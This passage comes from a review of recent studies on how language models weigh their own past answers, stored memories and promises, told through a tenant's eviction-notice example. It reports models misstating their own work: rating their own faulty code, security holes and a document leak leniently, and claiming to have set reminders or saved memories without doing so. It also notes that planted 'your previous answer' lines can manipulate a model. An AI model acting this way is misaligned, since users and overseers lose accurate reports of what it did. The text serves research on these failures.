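Models can also fail to use information in their context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave models a test that psychologists use on people. In some trials, a model received a pair of words and repeated the second. In others, it received only the first word and made up the second. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

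All six open models identified every one of their own words when asked in the same trial who had produced them. When asked after a block of ten or twenty pairs, they correctly identified on average only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Without feedback on their answers, the gap widened, with 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's identified correctly, because the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, still distinguished its own words from the user's well.

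The earlier trials stayed in the same conversation throughout. But the models had repeated the user's words as well as producing their own, so every word appeared in a model's turn. To answer correctly, a model had to check whether the user had supplied the word first. Assistants often restate what people tell them, so the same confusion could arise in real conversations. If the tenant had written in May that a friend thought the notice invalid, and the assistant had repeated this before giving its own view, a June model might need to reread the exchange carefully to tell whose judgement it was.

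The tests used single words and openly available models of modest size, so the rates may not carry over to leading assistants. Still, the result limits the previous inference, because reloading a transcript gives the model evidence of authorship that it may not use.

### Asking what it would have said

When the only record is a line in a summary, the tenant might ask the assistant, "Would you really have told me that?" The answer draws on the model's general picture of itself, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that this picture is mostly not specific to the model.

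The researchers tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviours including bias, lying under pressure and breaking policies while using tools. In one evaluation, the models answered exam questions and then faced pushback, and the researchers recorded how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. They then asked the models to predict their own rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

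| What the prediction used | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

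Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The largest models predicted AI behaviour better but showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was more flattering answers, with models estimating rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

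The finding is open to some doubt because, on some evaluations, the models behaved so alike that each had little distinctive behaviour to predict. They differed much more on the two tests of agents following policies, and there self-predictions did slightly better than generic ones (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02), though all four figures are weak. The study also measured forecasts of behaviour, not recognition of past statements, so applying it to the tenant's question is an extrapolation. It is compatible with Lindsey's results, since comparing a particular word with a stored prediction is a much narrower task than describing one's own habits.

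Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own measured behaviour on some parts of an evaluation and asked it to predict its behaviour on the rest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, reached 0.28 from the same histories. The models did no better with their own histories than with another model's, so any useful information was in the record and available to any reader.

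If the June assistant tells the tenant that it would never have called a valid notice invalid, its claim is roughly a language model's prediction of what AI assistants do, biased in its own favor. She could better check what it said by rereading the May conversation.

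## Does calling a statement the model's own change how much it counts?

Models rarely recognise their own words, so the June assistant will usually need a label to identify the May verdict as its own. The test of weight is whether that label makes the verdict count for more. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to running this test. Their results disagree, perhaps partly because they used different kinds of statement: a single letter, a number on a scale, a short argument and a piece of computer code.

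### An answer left in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. After the model chose, a second prompt gave it advice supposedly from another language model, along with the adviser's stated accuracy, between 50% (no better than guessing) and 100%. The researchers made up this advice, which agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. In half of the conditions, the model's first answer stayed visible in the conversation, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The model then gave a final answer.

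The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. This let them learn its first opinion, remove every trace of it and ask again, which is impossible with people who remember what they just said.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are noise, because the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, and a model that leans 60 to 40 will sometimes pick the other option. But noise doesn't explain why seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points on average, even though the prompt contained no new evidence for it. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average.

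Psychologists call the human version *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to think better of an option because one has chosen it. A model whose confidence rises from 75% to 96% has moved from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 24 to 1. That increase would be justified if an independent witness who is right eight times as often as wrong had confirmed the answer. The model's own earlier answer is not independent evidence, so the increase is not warranted whether the model treats that answer as a commitment or as testimony.

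Kumaran and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the bias. Gemma might have been copying the visible answer without reading the question again. To test this, they asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the visible answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was the one it had given, so it was reading the question. Text in the prompt might also outweigh knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, they invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the same place. The bias remained. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

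In the last check, Gemma was told that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. It changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. The published prompt alters only the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the same position in the conversation, and crediting it to another model was enough to remove the effect of showing it.

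The bias also appeared in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, where a visible answer reduced changes of mind by 15 to 25 percentage points. Later studies suggest that newer models behave differently.

### The label on an answer the model rejects

In the latitude experiment, the answer labelled as the model's own was one it had chosen. Two 2026 studies applied the label to positions the model did not favour.

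Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They first told each model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong answer, and dropped the cases where it refused. The same model then answered the question normally in a new session. If it was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. One version of the prompt didn't say who wrote the argument, while the other added a note that "this reasoning was produced by you in a separate earlier session". Of the wordings in the four studies, this note is the closest to what a memory layer might insert.

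The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer.

| Model | No author given | Called the model's own | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |
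| Mean | 48.7% | 55.7% | +7.1 |

The label increased flips in all seven models, but unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B flipped almost every time without it, so its rate could hardly rise. Among the three Qwen models, the effect shrank as model size increased. The most and least stable models differed by 80 points, far more than the label's effect on any model.

The effect doesn't seem to come from models finding their own reasoning more convincing. When no author was given, a model's own ten-sentence arguments flipped it 50.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for arguments from other models. Some models were flipped more often by their own arguments, and some by those of other models. If a model doesn't recognise its own style, its own unlabelled arguments aren't especially persuasive to it.

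How often models abandoned correct answers also depended on the subject. Averaged over both versions, the rate was 74.7% in professional law and 20.9% in elementary mathematics. The tenant's question involves both subjects, because counting the days is arithmetic and deciding which day to start from is a legal question.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether a hospital short of beds should treat a young adult or a parent of three children first. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and for most models the researchers could see the probability of each number. They picked a number that the model had given some probability but had not favoured, and put it in a fresh prompt with a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions called the previous answer "the user's"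 or "another AI assistant's".

Wang and Koch say that a model "commits" if the planted number becomes more probable than the model's original top choice. The word is misleading here, because a model's probabilities can shift this way without the model being answerable for anything or bound to anything later. *Take-up* is a safer name for the shift.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | "The user's" | "Another AI assistant's" |
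|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

When GPT-4o was told that a position it had not favoured was its own, it adopted that position nine times in ten, compared with about one time in six when told that the position was another AI's. The gap is much smaller in the last five models, which Wang and Koch treat as the newer group, but Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still adopted an answer presented as their own nearly three times as often as one presented as another AI's.

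A low figure here doesn't mean that a model resists planted numbers in general. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted number in 12% of trials when the prompt called it the model's previous answer, but in 85% when the prompt said "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully". All five newer models shifted more in response to this instruction than to a supposed memory, while GPT-4o did the reverse. The newer models may have read "consider" as a request to choose that number. The same May verdict could therefore influence a model quite differently in June depending on whether a developer words the entry as a report of a past answer ("You told the tenant the notice is invalid") or as an order ("Treat the notice as invalid").

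### Wording and position

Wang and Koch's line differs from a neutral one by including both "Note that" and "your". They tested the effect of each on 20 of the dilemmas with four models. With the models pooled, removing "your" lowered take-up significantly, but removing "Note that" did not. They conclude that "your" accounts for the effect.

The pooled result averages four models that responded differently to the wording. GPT-4o needed both parts of the line for a large effect. It took up the planted position in 80.6% of trials with the full line, 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with "Note that" alone, and 10.8% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough to raise the rate from 10.0% with the neutral line to 35.8%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini barely responded to any of the wordings.

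The neutral line read "An earlier response to this question was: 3". In both responsive models, an unattributed answer had about as much influence as one credited to another AI. An extracted record that keeps "notice invalid" but not who said it might likewise have no more influence than a stranger's opinion, though 20 moral dilemmas are weak evidence for this.

A memory layer can also signal authorship without a label, by placing text in the assistant's own turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect of placement in ten models that rated their own work, as a programming agent does when it reviews its code before submitting it. Each model wrote code or took an action with a tool, then rated how correct or risky the work was from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the work appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the other versions,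 it appeared in an earlier assistant turn or in the same turn as the rating. Khullar and colleagues use *self-attribution bias* to mean that a model rates its work more leniently when it appears in an assistant turn than when it appears in the user's message.

Ratings depended much more on where the work appeared in the conversation than on who the prompt said had written it. When the baseline prompt said that the model had written the code, or that another model had, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. In one test, GPT-5 rated its own fixes for real software bugs, and the researchers ran each fix to see whether it worked. In the baseline, GPT-5 rated a working fix above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix was in an earlier assistant turn and to 89% when the model rated it in the same turn, mostly because it rated broken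 fixes too highly. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code containing a security hole that someone had tricked them into writing. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Placing text in the rater's own turn wasn't always enough to produce the bias either. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when the code placed there came from another model. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can compare text in its turn with an internal trace of what it was about to say. But placed text did shift ratings in some tests with ready-made scenarios that the rating model had not produced. Giving a model more room to reason before rating did not consistently help.

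Changing the author's name removed Gemma's bias and moved GPT-4o by more than 70 points, but it hardly changed the code ratings. One difference between the studies is how much the model had to judge by. The latitude answer was a single letter and the moral position a single number, so the model could learn nothing from either except who had given it. The exam arguments contained some reasoning, and the label added 7.1 points on average. The code could be inspected in full, and the label added almost nothing. This pattern comes from only four studies, which used different models, tasks and measures, and none of them set out to test it. But it is what we would expect if models rely more on the source when they can't check the statement itself. The tenant's "notice invalid" can't be checked if the notice is missing, so an authorship label would probably matter more for it than for a full account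 of how the assistant counted the days.

Reloading the whole May conversation gave the strongest case for adoption, but it also puts the model's own work back in its own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found lenient ratings. They didn't test conversations reloaded in a later session, so it is unknown whether the leniency would return there. They suggest copying the work into a new context before asking a model to judge it. For the tenant, that means having the assistant count the days from the notice without the May answer in its context.

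### Sticking and switching from the same pull

Giving extra weight to whatever the prompt marks as its own can cause a model to hold to its first answer against good advice, which looks stubborn, or to drop a correct answer after reading a bad argument, which looks weak.

Suppose that the June assistant reads the notice and puts the odds that it is valid at 2 to 1, and that it multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of any verdict recorded under its name. If the record contains "valid", the odds of validity rise to 6 to 1. The tenant then produces a letter from a housing adviser that should multiply the odds of invalidity by 4. The odds of validity fall to 6 to 4, so the assistant still calls the notice valid. Without the record, the letter would have lowered them to 2 to 4, and the assistant would have changed its mind. Now suppose that the record contains "invalid" instead. The same factor of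 3 lowers the odds of validity to 2 to 3, and the assistant drops its own reading without seeing any letter.

Nikeghbal and colleagues tested something like a conflict between two such pulls. After the model gave the right answer, which presumably stayed in the conversation, they added a note saying it had taken the opposite view in an earlier session. The note still made every model switch answers more often.

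Kumaran and colleagues attribute their results to two mechanisms, one concerning authorship and the other an excessive response to disagreement. When the adviser contradicted Gemma and its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials. Its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would warrant, while advice that agreed with its answer changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer, though simple deference would also make them overreact to agreement.

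The two mechanisms can offset each other. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its odds should fall from 3:1 to 9:7, leaving it 56% confident, so it should keep its answer. If it overreacts by the average amount, its confidence falls by about 48 points instead of 19, to 27%, and it switches. When it can see its own answer, it gains roughly 21 points and overreacts by a factor of about 2, which leaves it near 58%, close to the correct value. For GPT-4o, the overreaction was much stronger than the boost from seeing its own answer. It gave way to contrary advice in 87.9% of trials with its answer hidden and 83.8% with it visible. Labeling the May verdict "you told her this" would therefore have done little to protect it, right or wrong, once someone contradicted it.

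### Trust in a source, or something more

When a model gives extra weight to its own past statement, it may only be treating itself as a reliable source, and none of the four studies ruled this out.

In the latitude experiment, the prompt that credited the first answer to another model also described that model's accuracy as "unknown". Gemma had at least some indication of its own confidence but no comparable information about the other model, so disregarding the other model's answer was defensible. The comparison would have been fairer if the prompt had given the same accuracy for both answers.

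Nikeghbal and colleagues attributed arguments only to the model itself. When they showed models arguments that other models had written, they named no author. Their 7.1-point difference therefore compares "you wrote this" with no attribution, and naming any other author might have had a similar effect. The model also learns from the note that an earlier session argued for a different answer to the same question, which a reasonable reader would take into account. If the two sessions are equally reliable, the model's only reason to favour the later answer is what it thinks of the argument. A model that treats its past statements as testimony should therefore switch somewhat more often when it sees the note.

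The note is also false in an important respect, because it leaves out that the researchers ordered the model to argue for that answer. The same could happen to the tenant. In May she might have asked for the best case that the notice was valid, to prepare for the landlord's reply, and a summariser might have stored the result as the assistant's opinion. If the assistant later changed its answer because of that entry, the cause would be a bad record, and we could conclude little from the mistake about how attached the assistant is to its own past statements.

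Wang and Koch come closest to a fair comparison, since their prompts differ only in the author named. But the prompts gave no information about how good each author's judgement was, and Wang and Koch describe the result as a credibility ordering, with the model first, the user second and another AI last, which is how one would rank witnesses. They also tried the labels only on moral dilemmas. Someone asked for her own view on a dilemma has a reason to consult what she said before, because it is evidence of her view. The validity of the tenant's notice doesn't depend on the assistant's view, so the result may not carry over to questions like that.

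Trust doesn't easily explain why Gemma became 21 points more confident when the only addition was its own answer. Its confidence with the answer hidden was already well matched to its accuracy, so that figure already included whatever trust it deserved as a source. Raising it because of the same opinion counts the evidence twice. Either Gemma gave the answer weight because it was its own, or it treated the answer as a report from a reliable source and failed to notice that the source was itself. A reader of testimony can make this second mistake, as when an assistant counts three restatements of one verdict as three verdicts. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would make a visible answer more convincing.

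Even if a model gave its own statements more weight than any degree of reliability could justify, that would show only that it is sensitive to authorship. It could still fail the other three tests of commitment. Similarly, a sports fan gives her own team's penalty claims too much weight, but she isn't answerable for them.

Wang and Koch tested whether models keep a position when challenged. After a model adopted a planted position, they argued for the one it had originally favoured. Seven of the models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. Wang and Koch present this as a sign that models defend what they have committed to. They also report that who the position was credited to made no difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept it about 24% of the time whether it had been credited to the model, the user or another AI.

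Two features of the method weaken both claims. First, the challenge came in a separate call that repeated the label but left out the model's earlier reply and its reasons, so the model was responding to the label and a counterargument with no earlier stand to defend. Second, the comparison between labels covers only the positions that the model had taken up. GPT-4o took up 17% of positions under "another AI assistant's", probably those it already half favoured, and nearly all of them under "your", including some it had little liking for. If initial liking affects survival and the label does not, the first group should survive better. Equal survival could therefore mean that the "your" label helped the less favoured positions survive, or that initial liking had little effect.

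None of these studies measured whether models announce a change of mind. Kumaran and colleagues and Wang and Koch asked for an answer in a fixed format with at most a sentence or two of reasons. Nikeghbal and colleagues counted phrases in longer replies and found about six times as many expressions such as "upon reconsideration" when a model switched answers as when it kept its answer. Those phrases refer to the answer the model had just given, so the count doesn't show whether a model ever disowned the argument from the supposed earlier session or told the user that it had now argued both ways, which the tenant would need.

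If anything, the code ratings are evidence against commitment. Someone who answers for her work has a reason to look for its faults, since she will have to fix them. Models found fewer faults in their work when it appeared in their own turn. An assistant with the same tendency would fail to notice the miscount of the notice period and so stand by it, and the tenant would get neither a correction nor an explanation.

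### How far these experiments are from a memory feature

No statement in the four studies reached a model through a deployed memory feature. No software chose what to store, reworded it, or searched for it weeks later. Gemma's latitude answers came word for word from earlier in the same conversation. Nikeghbal and colleagues used an argument from another session, but they had requested it and inserted the exact text themselves. Wang and Koch planted positions that the models had not favoured. Khullar and colleagues used work that the model had just produced or that they had placed in its turn, and they say that they did not study long exchanges or compacted transcripts.

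The source of the label differed too. In the latitude and moral experiments, the model learned from the user's message what it had said before. A model has some reason to doubt this, since users can be mistaken or lie. Wang and Koch point out the risk of manipulation, and a landlord with access to the chat could manipulate the model by writing "your previous answer was that the notice is valid". A memory layer might put the same words among the standing instructions, where a model may give them more authority. The newer models responded strongly to a plain instruction, which suggests that the placement could matter, but this is a guess.

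The experiments also repeated the original question, which gave every model an occasion to reconsider. In June the tenant asks for help with a letter, not whether the notice is valid, and the verdict the letter depends on is already in the record. An assistant might build on that verdict without reopening the question, whether the record attributes it to the assistant or to someone else. Its reply would look the same whether it was standing by its word or hadn't thought to check.

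## Do promises and agreements survive from one session to the next?

The June assistant can reread the notice if it loses its verdict, but it has nothing to reread if it loses its promise. The difference between commitment and testimony is also greatest for promises. An assistant can hold a verdict with 80% confidence, but it either raises the appeal deadline or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, it has broken its word unless she released it from the promise.

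### What a store would have to hold

Researchers who design cooperating software agents have a standard way to write down a commitment. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-part version, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a window of time, unless something releases the debtor.

| Part | The tenant's promise | What can happen if the record lacks it |
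|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The assistant | A later session takes the entry for the tenant's own to-do |
| Creditor | The tenant | Anyone in the conversation seems able to cancel it |
| Action | Raise the appeal deadline | Only the topic remains |
| Condition | She opens a new session | The assistant can't tell that the reminder is due |
| Window | Before the deadline passes | The reminder comes too late to help |
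| Release | She says she doesn't need it | The assistant drops it on a guess, or never drops it |

These six entries stay the same after the assistant has given the reminder, so a store also needs a status that changes, such as open, done or released.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count open commitments as part of an agent's *persistent state*, the lasting records that can shape what it does next, alongside permissions, credentials and audit logs. For each stored item, they ask, among other things, what permits it to influence an action, where it came from, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an "executable commitment". A developer who assigns one of these types has largely decided, before the model reads the item, whether it will be treated as testimony or as the model's own commitment. In the 435 works they coded, Ding and colleagues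 found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing it or giving it up, which would include releasing a promise.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Storing a promise in memory doesn't help if the assistant had no means of keeping it. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes might say "I will remind you tomorrow." Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, won't be running at the right time, or needs someone else to act and can't instruct them. An empty commitment can be detected from a single reply and the agent's configuration. If the agent has a suitable tool but doesn't call it in the same turn, the promise is *unanchored*.

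Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about how the software runs, 45.9% of replies failed. Most of those contained an empty promise, and the rest (8.7% of all replies) claimed to have acted already, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". The failure rate was 82.0% for requests to remember something for next time, which are closest to the tenant's case. When the models had a tool for saving memories, 10.4% of all replies still claimed to have saved something without calling the tool.

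The overall failure rate depends on which requests are tested. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, because chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contained almost none. Commands from a collection made for voice assistants failed 26.2% of the time. The automatic checker also marked as empty some replies that human annotators read as honest refusals or questions, but the overall rate is still at least 31.5% after allowing for that. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies, mostly because it declined or asked first. It also graded the replies, including its own.

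Giving the small models plain facts about their software cut failures to 25.0% when they had no tool, but had no effect when they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite flagged replies worked better and caused few needless refusals when a scheduler was available. But the rewrite only removes the promise of a reminder, so the reminder still isn't set.

The assistant's promise to the tenant comes due when she returns, so keeping it requires memory but not a scheduler. But if separate software decides what to save, the assistant that made the promise in May might have had no way to know whether it would be available in a later session.

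### "I have chosen a word"

In the hangman study described earlier, the model's claim to have chosen a secret word is a commitment whose content nobody writes down.

Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of model and method. They asked the model to reveal its chosen word, and also asked whether each of five words that fit the letters so far was its choice. The model passed if it confirmed the word it revealed and no other. Ordinary chat models passed in 2% to 12% of games, and four memory products passed in 0% to 14%. These products save what appears in the conversation, and the choice never appeared there. Some models denied every candidate, while others confirmed several.

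The same thing happened when a model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Ordinary chat models passed 2% to 26% of the time, so a student could question a "patient" at length even though it had no fixed illness.

In Hangman, a private note, usually under 100 tokens long, fixed most of the problem when software made the model rewrite it every turn. Models passed 76% to 100% of games this way, compared with 12% to 78% when they chose when to write. The patient game was harder, and one model passed only 18% of the time even with forced rewriting. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its promises therefore has reason to make the software record them rather than leave that to the model.

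Suppose the May assistant worked out the appeal deadline privately and told the tenant only, "I'll remind you of the appeal deadline." The June assistant could then find a complete record of the promise and still not know the date.

### Offers that become instructions

An assistant can promise a reminder on its own, but it needs the tenant's agreement before it acts on her behalf. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether agents keep track of such agreements. In their leading example, an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second.

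The researchers built 160 such scenarios into histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. An agent scored a point only if it acted correctly in both versions, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero. Four models scored between 0.03 and 0.14 when given the entire history, and between 0.00 and 0.10 with no history. The best score with any of four memory products was 0.23, though some of these products do well on benchmarks of what users said or prefer.

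Giving a model more of the record of past sessions could make its behavior worse. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to one product's memories, Qwen acted on offers the user had ignored 53% of the time, up from 26%. Adding whether the user had accepted each proposal was much more useful. It raised DeepSeek's score from 0.07 to 0.41, though Gemini stayed near zero either way.

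The researchers also read the stored notes of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents had recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. "The assistant offered" had become something like "the user wants". An assistant that treats such a note as testimony still goes wrong, because it mistakes its own suggestion for an instruction from the tenant.

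Chen and colleagues propose a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, how far it extends and which lines of dialogue support this. Software checks the ledger before any consequential action. With one memory product, this reduced unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek. Agreement in real conversations is less clear than in the test. In a public collection of chat logs, users gave no response to 24.3% of assistants' proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, and agents in a further analysis treated silence and implicit acceptance alike. If the tenant answered the offer of a reminder with "thanks, that's a relief", the value of a field that allows only "accepted" or "not accepted" would depend on how the software interpreted her reply.

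### A user's claim as the agent's own note

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's words as its own. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks on two agent frameworks with sixteen models. In a five-turn first session, a user puts forward a doubtful claim. The researchers then erase the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new session, so the claim can persist only through files the agent chose to write.

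In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and calls keeping everything "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this in its profile of the user. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, yet the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already agree with, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap was still 28.4 points between runs of the same task. In a test with one model, a strong instruction against saving also lowered the rate, from 35.3% to 29.3% in one framework and from 36.5% to 29.9% in the other. Newer models failed less often overall, but a saved claim still raised their failure rate from 16.8%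 to 40.8%.

The wording of the notes helps explain this. In 38.8% of runs the note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact or a procedure. In 25.0% it dropped the source. Suppose the tenant says in May, "My friend reckons a notice sent by email doesn't count", and the assistant writes in its notes, "Notices sent by email are invalid." In June the assistant finds this sentence in its own file, with no mention of the friend. An assistant that adopts its notes would defend the friend's guess as its own view, while one that weighs them as testimony would judge the guess by its own reliability instead of the friend's.

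Corrections had more effect when the user asked the agent to change its note. In Hermes-Agent, two turns of taking the claim back in conversation lowered failures on related questions from 36.3% to 33.6%, while two turns of asking the agent to fix or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%. The same could apply to promises. If the tenant mentions in passing that she has already appealed, the entry may stay open unless something updates it.

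### Who can release the assistant

The tenant can release the assistant from its promise because it made the promise to her. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call this power *standing*. On their account, the creditor has standing, as does anyone she names to decide or anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager doesn't have standing just because he outranks the creditor.

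An assistant that keeps its promises still has to weigh other people's reports about whether those promises hold. If someone says "Alice told me she doesn't need it," that can't release the assistant from its promise to Alice, but it is testimony that she may have released it, and the assistant should ask her. Anyone can report that "the room is closed on Friday," but the assistant should check it.

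Wei and colleagues tested this with 1,440 scripted episodes in a workplace chat. A colleague asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The assistant's promise is prefilled, so every model starts from the same words. Later somebody cancels the request, and then the condition is met. The table gives results for episodes with no stated policy on who may cancel.

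| Model | Dropped a promise nobody cancelled | Acted although the creditor had cancelled | Dropped it, without asking her, on the word of a colleague or bot without standing | Acted when a colleague revived what the creditor had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% | 72% |
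| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged the cancellation but still booked the room a few turns later. The larger models kept track of the creditor's cancellation, but they also dropped promises when other people told them to. When a colleague directly said "don't book it", Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Llama's figures mostly reflect forgetting, since it dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled. Some of the drops in the first column came from one badly specified task, but the conclusions hold without it.

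A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise made the larger models check with the creditor but didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on cancelled promises. Wei and colleagues then added a line naming the creditor of the open promise. Gemma acted after a valid release 74% of the time with this line, up from 53% without it, apparently because the line still called the promise open. When the line also recorded the release, the rate fell to 32%. So a memory layer that stores "promised the tenant a reminder" without a status could make an assistant more likely to remind her about an appeal she has already filed.

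The models could also keep the ledger themselves, which cut this error to 4% for Gemma and 6% for Qwen3.5-9B. But without the policy, in 42% to 85% of runs they recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel, and then acted on those entries. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's score for fully correct handling from 49% to 83%.

Everything here happened in one continuous chat of at most 29 steps. A model that loses track of a cancellation while the words are still in its context is unlikely to do better with a summary that leaves them out. The tenant's case has fewer speakers, but still more than one. Her sister might use the same laptop to tell the assistant that the appeal is sorted, or the tenant might paste in an email from the landlord saying there is no need to appeal. Only the tenant can release the assistant from its promise, so it should still mention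 the deadline or ask her.

### Remembering at the right moment

Even an accurate entry has no effect until the model acts on it. That requires what psychologists call *prospective memory*, remembering to do something at a later time or when a cue appears. The tenant will ask for help with a letter without mentioning the promise, so the model has to remember it unprompted.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recall a fact when asked and whether they would raise it unprompted. In one example, a user mentions early in a conversation that her cello is in the boot of the taxi, and much later says she has arrived. The model should remind her about the cello without being asked. Frontier models answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, correctly about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Unprompted reminders were much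 harder. GPT-4.1 gave them in 73% of cases when the cue came alone, but in only 37% when the same message also contained an unrelated request. The tenant's message in June resembles the second case, because it is mostly a request for something else.

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 98% and 92%. It also reminded people too readily, handling only 44% of cases correctly when the danger had already passed, though for an appeal deadline an unnecessary reminder is better than a missed one.

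GPT-4.1 scored 60% overall with the full conversation in its context, but 41% to 53% with three systems that searched stored memories, because a message like "I've arrived" has almost no words in common with the memory it should retrieve, "the cello is in the boot". A system that kept key facts permanently in the prompt scored 62%. In these tests, the user had mentioned something without asking for a reminder, and models do worse on such implicit cases than on explicit ones. A stored line that begins "promised to remind her" might therefore prompt a model more reliably.

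Cancellations and new dates add to the difficulty. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) simulates a week of 80 steps with 81 delayed tasks. At each step the agent does an everyday activity and decides whether any task is due, while decoys and changes of plan accumulate. The benchmark scores agents with F1, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. An agent that does seven of ten due tasks, plus three that aren't due, has an F1 of 14/(14 + 3 + 3), or 70%.

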